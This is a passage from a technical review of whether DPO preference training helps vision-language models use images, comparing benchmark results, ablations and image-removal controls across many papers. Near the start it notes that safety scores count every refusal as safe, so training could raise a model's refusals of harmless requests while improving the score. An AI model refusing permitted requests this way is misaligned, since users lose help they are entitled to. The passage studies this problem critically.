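On 275 held-out requests, ordinary DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's share of safe responses from 61% to 82%, and adding blind responses, which are written without the image, raised it to 89%. Training only on pairs that contrasted the chosen response with the blind one left the share at 61%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the blind responses.

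The safety rate also can't detect modality cheating, because it counts every refusal as safe. A model that refused to discuss the suitcase would get a perfect score. Preference training could therefore increase modality cheating while raising the score. Measuring this would require testing the model before and after DPO on harmless requests with suspicious wording.

Results on MM-SafetyBench, another safety benchmark, suggest which inputs the training affected. The benchmark presents harmful requests as plain text, with a generated picture, with the key phrase written as an image, or with both. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

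| LLaVA-1.5 | Text only | Generated picture | Phrase as image | Picture and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.1 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 75.6 | 45.2 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Blind preference optimization | 58.0 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 63.0 |

Nearly all of the advantage of training with blind responses over ordinary DPO came from text-only requests, although the blind responses should have taught the model to pay more attention to images. When the image contained the harmful phrase, training with them did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO lowered the success rate by about 10 points when the phrase was in the image and by only 1.5 on plain text.

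In this case, ordinary DPO mainly changed how the model responded to requests with images. The model may have learned to pay more attention to the image's content. It may also have learned to respond to the wording, since all its training requests identified the item only in the image. The benchmark's requests with a phrase in the image are presumably worded similarly, so refusing vague requests would help there too.

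### When text and image disagree

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested directly whether DPO changes which input a model trusts. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question with two short passages that supported different wrong answers. One passage was ordinary text and the other was a picture of text. They counted how often the model gave each passage's answer in all three of its attempts, and computed the gap

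$$G = 100\times\frac{\text{image followed} - \text{text followed}}{\text{image followed} + \text{text followed}}$$

A gap of 100 means that the model only ever followed the image, and −100 that it only followed the text.

The training set had 1,834 preference pairs. Each pair was built from a question and a picture of a passage in which the correct answer had been replaced with a false one. The chosen response was the true answer, and the rejected response was the false answer in the picture. The model was trained with DPO for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$ and then tested on a different dataset.

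| Order of the two passages | Gap before DPO | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Image first, then text | −68.9 | −88.1 |
| Text first, then image | 68.5 | 65.6 |

Before DPO, the model followed whichever input came last, image or text, more than five times as often as the other. DPO lowered this ratio slightly when the image came last, from 5.3 to 4.8, but raised it from 5.4 to almost 16 when the text came last.

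The second change looks large partly because the gap is a ratio. If the model followed the text 73% of the time both before and after DPO, and its use of the image fell from 13% to 5%, the gap would go from about −70 to −87. Across both orders, the model followed the image in 41.1% of cases before DPO and 38.2% after, a difference of 16 answers out of 540. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO shifted the model's preference without making it more balanced, which is a fair reading of such a small change.

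The experiment differs considerably from hallucination training. All its training pairs rewarded the model for contradicting the picture, whereas in a hallucination dataset the chosen response is supposed to agree with it. Many of the true answers were also probably facts the language model had already learned, so it could often distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one without the picture. The result shows that DPO can make a model rely less on images when the labels reward doing so, but not that ordinary preference data has this effect.

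Lee and colleagues also found that a model's apparent preference for text depends a lot on the setup. One LLaVA-1.6 model followed the text almost exclusively in both orders, with gaps near −95. In a simpler test with a single passage, Qwen2.5-VL had a gap of 9.7 in favour of images. When it processed images LLaVA's way, with its weights unchanged, the gap became −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. So two models can rely on images to different degrees because of how they cut up and resize them. In image-removal tests, removing the images from DPO would presumably do less harm to a model that already gets less out of them.

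### Signs that ordinary DPO uses the image

Xie and colleagues found that about 60% of the growth in LLaVA-1.5-7B's preference gap depended on the image. This remains the most direct sign that ordinary DPO can learn from images. Some results on trained models also support this, though less clearly.

Luo and colleagues also tested the training methods on ViLP's Prior items. The table shows how many items of each type LLaVA-1.5-7B got right with the distractor facts after each kind of training. A method that strengthened only the model's text habits should improve results on Prior items but not on items where the image contradicts the question.

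| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Prior items (of 300) | Contradicting items (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 214 | 178 |
| Ordinary DPO on self-generated pairs | 215 | 188 |
| RLHF-V data and code | 225 | 177 |
| V-DPO | 218 | 177 |
| HA-DPO | 223 | 198 |
| Image-DPO | 225 | 205 |

The RLHF-V model fits that expectation. It gained 11 Prior items and lost one contradicting item. HA-DPO, which applies DPO to pairs of hallucinated and corrected responses, gained 20 contradicting items, close to Image-DPO's 27. Text habits that favour the expected answer do not easily explain that gain, but a weaker language prior could, because it would help on items designed to defeat that prior. V-DPO, which is meant to make the model use images more, gained nothing on the contradicting items, a reminder that these counts are noisy.

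#### Training the vision encoder

Most preference training freezes the vision encoder and changes only the connector and the language model. Fu and colleagues tried training the encoder as well, using LLaVA-1.6-7B and 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V. The idea is that if the preference loss contains useful information about images, letting it adjust the encoder should help. The caption of their results table reverses the frozen and trained labels used in their discussion. The figures here follow the discussion.

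| LLaVA-1.6-7B | DPO, encoder frozen | DPO, encoder trained | CHiP, encoder frozen | CHiP, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a false object | 11.0% | 10.1% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 38.9% | 38.3% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| AMBER, object coverage | 61.0% | 61.6% | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.73 | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.68 |

Ordinary DPO hallucinated slightly less on Object HalBench and AMBER when the encoder was trained, and it mentioned slightly more real objects. The differences amount to only 3 responses out of 300 on Object HalBench and about 6 out of 1,004 on AMBER, and the result on MMHal-Bench was slightly worse. With CHiP, training the encoder lowered AMBER's hallucination rate but also lowered coverage by almost three points. Fu and colleagues suggest that CHiP's several objectives may have competed with each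 other.

Even a clear gain from training the encoder would be ambiguous, because the additional trainable parameters could lower the loss in ways unrelated to what a particular picture shows. For instance, the encoder could learn to shift every image's features in a direction that leads to more cautious descriptions. The experiment is compatible with ordinary DPO learning from images, but it provides almost no evidence that it does.

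#### Telling descriptions apart

Fu and colleagues also compared how the models represent images and descriptions. They took 150 photographs, each with an accurate description and a hallucinated one, passed the images and texts through LLaVA separately, and plotted the last token's representation in two dimensions. After ordinary DPO, the accurate and hallucinated descriptions were in different regions, but the images were still far from both.

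Because the texts went in separately, the model must have told them apart by their wording, not by checking them against the pictures. That would fit the idea that DPO learns text cues. However, GPT-4 wrote both kinds of description, so they may differ in ways that real responses do not. A two-dimensional plot also loses most of the information in a representation. Fu and colleagues say in one place that ordinary DPO struggles to distinguish the two kinds of text and in another that it can, which suggests that the plots leave a lot of room for interpretation.

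#### How different the worse image is

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues is more informative about what models already get from images. CHiP contrasts the original image with a worse one, and they tried five ways to make the worse image. The figures are the percentages of Object HalBench responses that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Worse image in CHiP's contrast | Responses with a false object |
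|---|---|
| Original with added noise | 4.9% |
| Random crop of the original | 5.8% |
| Rotated original | 7.8% |
| Black image | 9.4% |
| Random image from the training set | 10.9% |
| No image contrast | 9.2% |

Contrasting the photograph with a black image or an unrelated one worked no better than using no contrast. Wang and colleagues saw the same on Bunny, which mentioned a false object in 40.7% of responses after training with a random image as the contrast, 27.0% with a small crop, and 44.3% with ordinary DPO. This is probably because the models can already tell a desk from a beach. They gain from a contrast that depends on finer details, such as whether the object beside the cup is a book or a mouse.

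By the same reasoning, a similar scene, such as another desk, is a better replacement picture in a swapped-image DPO run, because the hallucinations occur in the details.

### Blank and wrong images at test time

A blunter test is to ask a trained model about a missing image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten base models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each question came with its correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind, or a wrong image of a different kind. The 1,000 test questions covered subjects from chest X-rays to scanned documents.

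A second model judged each response to a black or wrong image, using a caption of the image the tested model had actually received. It counted a response as a "mirage" if the response answered the question as if the right image were there. Responses that pointed out the problem or only described the unrelated picture did not count. Before any extra training, the models' mirage rates ranged from 45% to 88%.

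A model with a high mirage rate may still use the images it is given. GPT-4o's results on ViLP's contradicting items show that it uses pictures when they are present. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the usual training never includes a blank or mismatched image, so the model doesn't learn to say that the evidence is missing. Instead, it gives an answer that would suit a typical image.

On 46% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. How much the image matters also varies between subjects. It raised accuracy by about 1 point in one domain and 77 points in another. A model that stopped using images entirely would score almost the same on a benchmark from the first kind of domain.

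After a separate stage that matched questions to the correct images, they trained the models to refuse when the image was black or wrong. This brought mirage rates down to between 3% and 18%, but it also made the models sometimes decline to answer about a valid image. For one model trained with four random seeds, the rate of mistaken refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Such a large spread from the same recipe is a good reason to be careful with DPO comparisons based on a single run.

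Training a model with only a contrast between images left its mirage rate near its starting value. The contrast rewarded the model when the correct image raised the probability of the right answer more than wrong images did, which is close to an image-conditional loss. This affects how much the model responds to the correct image but doesn't specify what it should say when there is no image. A lower hallucination rate after mDPO or CHiP therefore doesn't imply that the model would notice a missing image.

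None of these runs used DPO, but the test would suit the Bunny experiment well. Image-removed DPO trains a model to prefer one detailed description over another with no picture present, which is close to training it to produce mirages. Ordinary DPO always includes the picture. If the two models score the same on MMHal-Bench but the image-removed one describes black images more often, then the two kinds of training had different effects that the benchmark didn't measure. If their mirage rates also match, that would be stronger evidence that they learned the same text habits.

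## DPO gains across models and datasets

An image-removal test can show that a gain persists without images only if ordinary DPO produced a gain. Ordinary DPO improved Bunny by 0.17 points on MMHal-Bench. Gains have been larger with some other models and datasets, but several published runs left the model slightly worse.

### Before and after ordinary DPO

Papers that propose a new training method usually also train an ordinary DPO baseline, so they report results for a base model and its DPO version under the same test conditions. Wang and colleagues trained DPO versions of Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) uses the same data recipe for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and for Idefics2-8B, which is from a different model family. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues,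 2025) trains LLaVA-1.5-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the human-corrected pairs in RLHF-V. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses the 180,000 pairs in BPO, whose rejected responses come either from a model given a weakened image or from a language model that inserted errors.

In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) made their own preference pairs. A vision-language model wrote a detailed caption of each image. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that received the caption but not the image, then sorted the claims in sampled responses by whether they agreed with the caption. It wrote the chosen response from the claims that agreed and the rejected response from the rest.

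Each cell gives the result before and after ordinary DPO. The Object HalBench column shows the percentage of responses that mention a false object, and the AMBER column shows the percentage of descriptions with any hallucination. A dash means the paper does not report the figure.

| Paper | Model | Preference data | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bunny-3B | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 2.11 → 2.28 | 43.0 → 44.3 | 64.9 → 58.9 |
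| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 2.19 → 2.14 | 54.7 → 49.0 | 34.7 → 34.5 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 2.02 → 2.00 | 49.7 → 42.3 | 31.9 → 33.7 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 44.3 → 38.3 | 30.2 → 31.8 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | Idefics2-8B | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 2.62 → 2.48 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 7.6 → 8.1 |
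| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Own pairs, 21,400 | 2.26 → 2.44 | 56.5 → 12.9 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Own pairs, 21,400 | 2.16 → 2.65 | 51.2 → 15.4 | – |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V, over 5,000 | 2.78 → 3.29 | – | – |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RLHF-V, over 5,000 | 4.20 → 4.50 | – | – |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RLHF-V, over 5,000 | 4.61 → 4.92 | – | – |
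| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | BPO, 180,000 | 2.22 → 2.05 | 56.3 → 39.0 | 33.9 → 45.7 |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | BPO, 180,000 | 2.76 → 2.61 | 41.3 → 34.3 | 70.4 → 59.0 |

The MMHal-Bench score rose in seven of the twelve runs and fell in five. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so under the same assumptions as for Bunny, the standard error of each change is about 0.2. Only LLaVA-1.5-13B trained on Liu and colleagues' pairs and LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on RLHF-V gained at least two standard errors, about half a point each. Scores can't be compared between papers. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored anywhere from 2.02 to 2.78 before DPO, a larger difference than any DPO gain, and the papers used different versions of GPT as the judge.

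The gains depend heavily on the preference data. The five VLFeedback runs gained 0.05 points on average and the three RLHF-V runs gained 0.37, while the two BPO runs lost 0.16. The only published image-removal run used VLFeedback, on which ordinary DPO has done little for this score. The comparison with RLHF-V is confounded by $\beta$, which Li, Wang and colleagues set to 0.5, whereas the VLFeedback run on Bunny used 0.1. They also found that their own method worked worse at 0.1. More VLFeedback data may not help much. Wang and colleagues quote figures from another paper in which Qwen-VL-Chat went from 2.89 to 3.01 after training on all 80,000 examples, although the share of its Object HalBench responses with a false object fell from 36.0% to 25.3%.

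Ordinary DPO looks better on Object HalBench, where it improved results in eight of nine runs. Liu and colleagues report by far the largest gains, with their 7B model going from about 170 responses with a false object to about 39, out of 300. That result would be an excellent starting point for an image-removal test, but they report neither object coverage nor response length for these descriptions. The same model's MMHal-Bench score rose by only 0.18. A model that had learned to write much shorter descriptions could produce both results.

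The AMBER results show why coverage matters. After training on BPO, LLaVA-1.5-13B's coverage, the share of real objects it named, rose from 52.4% to 61.9%. More of its descriptions then contained at least one mistake, even though a slightly smaller share of the objects it named were false. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's hallucination rate fell by 11 points, but its coverage also fell, from 74.8% to 66.5%. By the rough count used earlier for Bunny, it dropped about 8.3 real objects and 1.3 false ones per 100 annotated objects. Leaving out objects at random would have removed about 0.8 false ones, so most of that improvement could come from naming fewer objects.

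Ordinary DPO can also damage general visual ability. On SEED-Bench, a test with 14,000 multiple-choice questions about images, LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 75.8% to 73.7% and LLaVA-1.5-13B from 67.5% to 53.5%. An image-removal experiment should include a test like this, because image-removed and ordinary DPO might score the same on a hallucination benchmark but differ a lot in general visual ability.

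Qiu and colleagues also looked at which pairs produce the gain. They used CLIP to measure how much better the chosen response matched the image than the rejected one, split BPO into four equal groups by that gap, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each group separately. They report that the share of Object HalBench responses with a false object fell from 54.7% for the base model to 41.3% after training on the group with the smallest gaps, but only to 52.7% after training on the group with the largest. They think models overfit to easy pairs, those with large gaps. This fits the saturation argument, since an easy pair's gradient soon shrinks. But when they measured difficulty with LLaVA's own probabilities, the pattern mostly disappeared.

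### Nine variants on two medical models

All the runs above use everyday photographs. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, with nine versions of DPO. Five contrast two responses to the same image, as ordinary DPO does, and some of these add a term that directly raises the probability of the correct response. Two contrast two images with one response, and two do both. All nine versions, and a run of plain supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses, used data from the same 10,000 instructions. The figures are average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of questions about radiology and pathology images.

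| Training | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.0 | 51.9 |
| Response contrast (5 versions) | 39.0 to 42.0 | 51.1 to 53.2 |
| Image contrast (2 versions) | 40.0 and 41.0 | 49.6 and 52.4 |
| Both contrasts (2 versions) | 40.1 and 41.9 | 50.9 and 51.8 |

The best DPO version beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.0 point on LLaVA-Med and 1.3 on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Given the number of test questions, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, and trying nine versions makes it more likely that one comes out ahead by luck. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit may come from additional training and not from the preferences. If so, a gain that survived image removal would be weak evidence about preference learning, because part of it never depended on the contrast between responses.

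They also asked two experts to check how models had read the image in 40 captions and 40 radiology reports. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a severe misreading, meaning one that could compromise a diagnosis. Ordinary DPO used rejected responses into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. MMedPO, the version with both contrasts, also adds noise to the medically important region of the image.

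| LLaVA-Med | Captions | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0 | 77.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Response and image contrast | 67.5 | 60.0 |

Ordinary DPO cut severe misreadings in captions from 33 outputs to 20, a drop of more than three standard errors, and did at least as well as the version with an added image contrast. This suggests that ordinary DPO improved the use of images, although vaguer wording could explain part of the drop. After ordinary DPO, the experts counted 22 cases where a report named too broad an area, such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe", up from 9. A vague statement is less likely to be severely wrong, and a model can learn to be vague without any image. But supervised fine-tuning raised the number of vague cases to 24 without a similar fall in severe errors, so vagueness probably doesn't explain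 the whole drop.

Kim and colleagues then built pairs around the errors the experts had found. GPT-4o changed one detail in a correct response, such as "right" to "left", and kept the length and tone the same. The researchers also looked for a second image that differed only in that detail. LLaVA-Med reached 45.5% with ordinary DPO, which contrasts responses, 45.6% with a contrast between images and 45.4% with both. Ordinary DPO gained 6.8 points over the base model and 4.5 over supervised fine-tuning, and adding the image contrast brought no further gain.

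Text cues should be weak in these pairs, unless one side or organ dominates the data. If so, ordinary DPO learned something from the images when the pairs offered little else to learn from. Training on the same pairs without the images would test this, and the gain is large enough to measure.

### What an image contrast adds to ordinary DPO

Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO makes too little use of the image, and they added an image-conditional loss to correct this. The resulting improvement is often read as confirming their explanation, but their full method, mDPO, also includes an anchor that keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely. They trained Bunny with each part left out. The last column gives the percentage of Object HalBench responses that mention an object not in the image.

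| Loss on Bunny-3B | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Ordinary DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary DPO and image contrast | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

On MMHal-Bench, the anchor alone added 0.08 and the image contrast alone added 0.22, but together they added 0.68, so more than half of the gain appeared only when both were present. The image contrast alone scored about one standard error above ordinary DPO, so this benchmark by itself doesn't show that it helps. The evidence from Object HalBench is stronger. There, the image contrast alone cut the share of responses with a false object by 10 percentage points, or about 2.5 standard errors, and the combined effect of the anchor and the image contrast was close to the sum of their separate effects.

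The anchor probably helps because the image contrast depends only on the difference between an answer's implicit reward with the correct photograph and with the crop. Suppose training raises the reward of "a laptop, a red cup and a book" to 1 with the correct photograph and leaves it at 0 with the crop. The difference is 1, but it is also 1 if the reward falls to −1 with the correct photograph and −2 with the crop, where the model has become less likely to give the right answer. The image contrast loss is 0.31 in both cases, while the anchor's loss is 0.31 in the first and 1.31 in the second.

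Pesaran zadeh and colleagues trained their own versions of mDPO and found that its benefits varied by model. On MMHal-Bench, mDPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.40 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.14 on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.32 on Idefics2-8B. On Object HalBench, it helped both LLaVA models but made Idefics2-8B slightly worse, with 7.3% of its responses mentioning an object not in the image, compared with 6.0% under ordinary DPO.

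Li, Wang and colleagues contrast the correct photograph with three worse ones chosen to be wrong in different ways. On RLHF-V data, their method beat ordinary DPO on MMHal-Bench by 0.22 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.13 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.11 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When the worse images were random photographs, both Qwen models scored lower than after ordinary DPO. mDPO scored below ordinary DPO on LLaVA (2.99 against 3.29), but they ran it with its original $\beta$ of 0.1 and used 0.5 for their own method, so the comparison changes both the method and $\beta$.

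The image contrast helped most on Bunny, where ordinary DPO had done little, and added less where ordinary DPO had already raised the score. This pattern would fit the contrast supplying what ordinary DPO misses. The Qwen models also had less room to improve, since they started at 4.2 and 4.6 out of 6.

### A matched comparison with mixed results

Liu and colleagues object to the image-conditional loss on mathematical grounds. The normalizing term in the implicit reward cancels in ordinary DPO because both responses share an image. The image contrast compares two different images, and what remains is

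$$\beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)}$$

which the published loss simply leaves out. It therefore does not follow from the preference model behind DPO, although nothing in the mathematics prevents it from working in practice.

Their alternative, SymMPO, keeps the image fixed within each comparison. For each photograph, they find the most similar one in the dataset and write a correct response for that second photograph. If the first shows a desk with a book and the second a desk with a mouse, the model learns to prefer the book answer for the first and the mouse answer for the second. These preferences conflict, so the model can't fit both from text alone. SymMPO adds this to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor and a term that keeps the two margins similar.

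If the main problem with ordinary DPO is neglect of the image, SymMPO should beat it. Liu and colleagues trained ordinary DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same data with the same settings.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | Ordinary DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.16 | 2.65 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
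| AMBER yes-or-no questions, accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| AMBER yes-or-no questions, accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 71.3% | 69.2% | 83.8% | 84.9% |
| Object HalBench, responses with a false object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Object HalBench, responses with a false object | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.2% | 15.4% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

The AMBER questions are directly about objects, their attributes and their relations. Ordinary DPO didn't improve accuracy on them, while both image-contrasting methods gained at least 8.8 points over the base model. This is some of the better evidence that ordinary DPO doesn't train visual ability. However, the F1 score, another summary of the same answers, rose from 74.5 to 82.6 after ordinary DPO on the 7B model, and reached 86.3 with mDPO. Because accuracy and F1 give such different results for ordinary DPO, the size of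 its disadvantage is uncertain.

Ordinary DPO did best on Object HalBench. Out of 300 responses, its 7B model produced about 20 fewer with a false object than either of the others, a difference of a little over two standard errors. The 13B result is slightly weaker but in the same direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their data, since the automatic captions describe scenes broadly and may introduce errors about fine details. But ordinary DPO used the same captions, so caption errors can't explain the difference unless the image-contrasting methods are more sensitive to them.

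Longer descriptions are another possible explanation. On the 7B model, the share of responses with a false object was about 54% higher for mDPO than for ordinary DPO, but the share of mentioned objects that were false was only 15% higher (10.1% against 8.8%). This pattern would be expected if mDPO's descriptions named more objects, because each response would have more chances to include a false one. Coverage figures would show whether they did.

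### The image contrast without ordinary DPO

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing the comparison between responses and keeping the comparison between images. Their method, LPOI, finds an important object mentioned in the chosen response, such as a red cup on a desk, and gradually masks it. A red circle marks the masked area. In a list of three images, the cup is fully visible in the first, half hidden in the second and fully hidden in the third. The loss ranks the images so that the response mentioning the cup becomes less likely as more of the cup is hidden.

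They trained Idefics2-8B on 5,000 pairs with parts of the loss left out. The last two columns are percentages, as in the opening table.

| Loss on Idefics2-8B | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.62 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Image ranking only | 2.50 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Image ranking and anchor | 2.56 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Image ranking, anchor and ordinary DPO | 2.74 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

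Without the ordinary DPO loss, the model performed about the same as before training. An image ranking doesn't use the rejected response, so it can't teach the model that "mouse" is the wrong word for this desk. Dropping the comparison between responses hurt performance, which suggests that the comparison taught more than useless text habits.

The differences are small, though. The full loss beat the untrained model by 0.12 on MMHal-Bench, and the fall in its AMBER rate was about 12 descriptions out of 1,004, roughly one standard error. Idefics2-8B also rarely hallucinated before training, so there was little to fix. The ablation has no run with ordinary DPO alone, but in a separate comparison on 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO scored 2.29, well below the untrained model. Neither part of the loss seems to help this model by itself, and the evidence that the combination does is modest.

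### Why a better score does not prove the diagnosis

Adding an image contrast should help if ordinary DPO ignores images, but it could also help a model that already learns from images, by adding to what it learns from them. The second explanation is plausible because Xie and colleagues found that, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, more than half of the growth in the preference gap depended on the image.

The added terms also train the model more. Ordinary DPO starts with a loss of 0.69 on each pair, mDPO adds two terms of the same size, and LPOI's ranking of five images starts at $\log(5!)$, or 4.79. Loss values are not gradients, but at the same learning rate the extra terms will usually change the model more. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving each method 20 hours on the same GPU. Ordinary DPO still scored 2.29 on MMHal-Bench, against 2.71 for mDPO and 2.81 for LPOI, so more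 computation is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Fu and colleagues' black-image contrast, which did not help, also suggests this, although such an easy contrast adds little gradient after the first few steps.

It is harder to rule out that hallucinations fell partly because the models said less. In the medical comparison, one image contrast cut the share of contradicted statements in LLaVA-Med's captions from 19.6% to 9.4%, but the captions also included slightly fewer of the reference statements. On Bunny, part of mDPO's lower hallucination rate came with lower coverage. In the LLaVA-1.5-7B runs of Pesaran zadeh and colleagues, 27.5% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination with mDPO, compared with 33.7% with ordinary DPO. Coverage was nearly the same (52.5% versus 53.2%), so omission can't account for much of that difference.

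A more direct test would keep mDPO's image contrast and remove the image only from the ordinary DPO term. If this version matched mDPO, the ordinary DPO term would not need images, at least when another term supplies visual training. If it performed worse, the model must have been learning something from the images in that term.

### Models and datasets without the control

The direct tests cover only Bunny on a subset of VLFeedback and LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs it had generated itself. Of the groups whose DPO runs appear in this section, only Wang and colleagues report an image-removal run among their main experiments.

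There is no image-removal control for LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Idefics2-8B, either Qwen2.5-VL model or either medical model. There is also none for the RLHF-V and BPO datasets, the caption-based pairs of Liu and colleagues or the targeted medical pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B has no removal run on VLFeedback.

The most informative missing run may be image-removed DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B with RLHF-V. In the reward-model experiments, text alone predicted 85.5% of the RLHF-V labels. Ordinary DPO raised the model's MMHal-Bench score by 0.51 and its accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of more than 1,000 questions about misleading images and charts, from 47.7% to 55.6%. Image-removed DPO would therefore have enough text signal to learn from, and the gains from ordinary DPO are large enough to show whether it does. The medical pairs would be a good comparison because their text cues should be weak, so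 removing the images ought to eliminate most of the gain.

The newest models in these comparisons are the Qwen2.5-VL models from early 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about models released in 2026. Newer models are also harder to test this way. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary DPO reduced the number of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination from about 17 to 11. If image-removed DPO reduced it to 13 or 14, the difference would be too small to show whether the images mattered. The model's accuracy on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart, rose by only 0.3 points, so that gain is too small for the test as well. Testing models at this level requires a harder and much larger benchmark on which ordinary DPO still makes a clear difference.

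## The same control in supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers have run the image-removal control more carefully on other training methods than on DPO, mostly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks each against a known correct answer. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In blind training, researchers remove or mask every training image, then test the model with the images restored, following the same logic as image-removed DPO.

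### Physics and mathematics with black images

In *SEEPHYS PRO*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 physics problems and about 22,000 mathematics problems. They first used GPT-5-mini to keep only problems that seemed to need their images. For the blind runs, they replaced every training image with a black one and changed nothing else.

They tested the models on a benchmark of 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. The first version is entirely text, and the last is a single image containing everything, including a handwritten question. The table gives Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in percent on those two versions.

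| Version of the problem | Before training | Trained with images | Trained with black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in text | 9.9 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| All in the image | 6.4 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

Blind training did slightly better on both, by 2.6 and 2.2 points. Each difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, too small to conclude that black images are better. But the real images brought no measurable benefit, even on problems that existed only as images.

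Xiang and colleagues also point out that the gap between the two versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with images and 7.9 after blind training, and conclude that training does not close it. The gap grew partly because accuracy roughly doubled overall. Accuracy on the image version was 65% of accuracy on the text version before training, 59% after training with images and 62% after blind training, so the model's relative weakness on images hardly changed.

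The results on other benchmarks were mixed. In mathematics, blind training often recovered much of the normal gain and sometimes exceeded it. On two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, Qwen3-VL-4B clearly gained more from real images.

### What the black-image models learned from

The researchers had chosen problems that a model should not be able to solve without the image, so they ran three controls to explain the blind gains.

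They began by deleting part of the training text as well as masking the images. With 25% of the text deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B's blind gain peaked at about 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 points on MMK12, both mathematics benchmarks. With all of the text deleted, the peak gain was nearly zero on MathVerse and below one point on MMK12. Each peak is the highest gain over many checks during training, which noise tends to inflate, so a peak near zero is convincing evidence that the model gained little or nothing.

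Deleting all the text also deletes the problem, though, so the result doesn't show whether the model guesses answers from leftover clues or improves at mathematics by practising on incomplete problems. Deleting one kind of text at a time helps a little. The answer options were an identifiable source of the gain in mathematics, but no single kind of text explained the gain in physics.

Xiang and colleagues next varied the share of masked images from 10% to 90%. Qwen3-VL-4B's early gains on two physics benchmarks stayed positive and showed no steady trend. They argue that a gain caused by some peculiarity of black images would have changed steadily with their share. The result also suggests that adding more real images did not reliably help.

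The last control was for format. These models earn reward for putting the final answer in a required form, so some of the gain could come from learning that form. The researchers therefore counted only the improvement after the format reward had passed 90%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with images and 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse it gained 9.6 and 3.9 points. Format can't explain gains of that size, but the images mattered much more on MathVerse than on MMK12.

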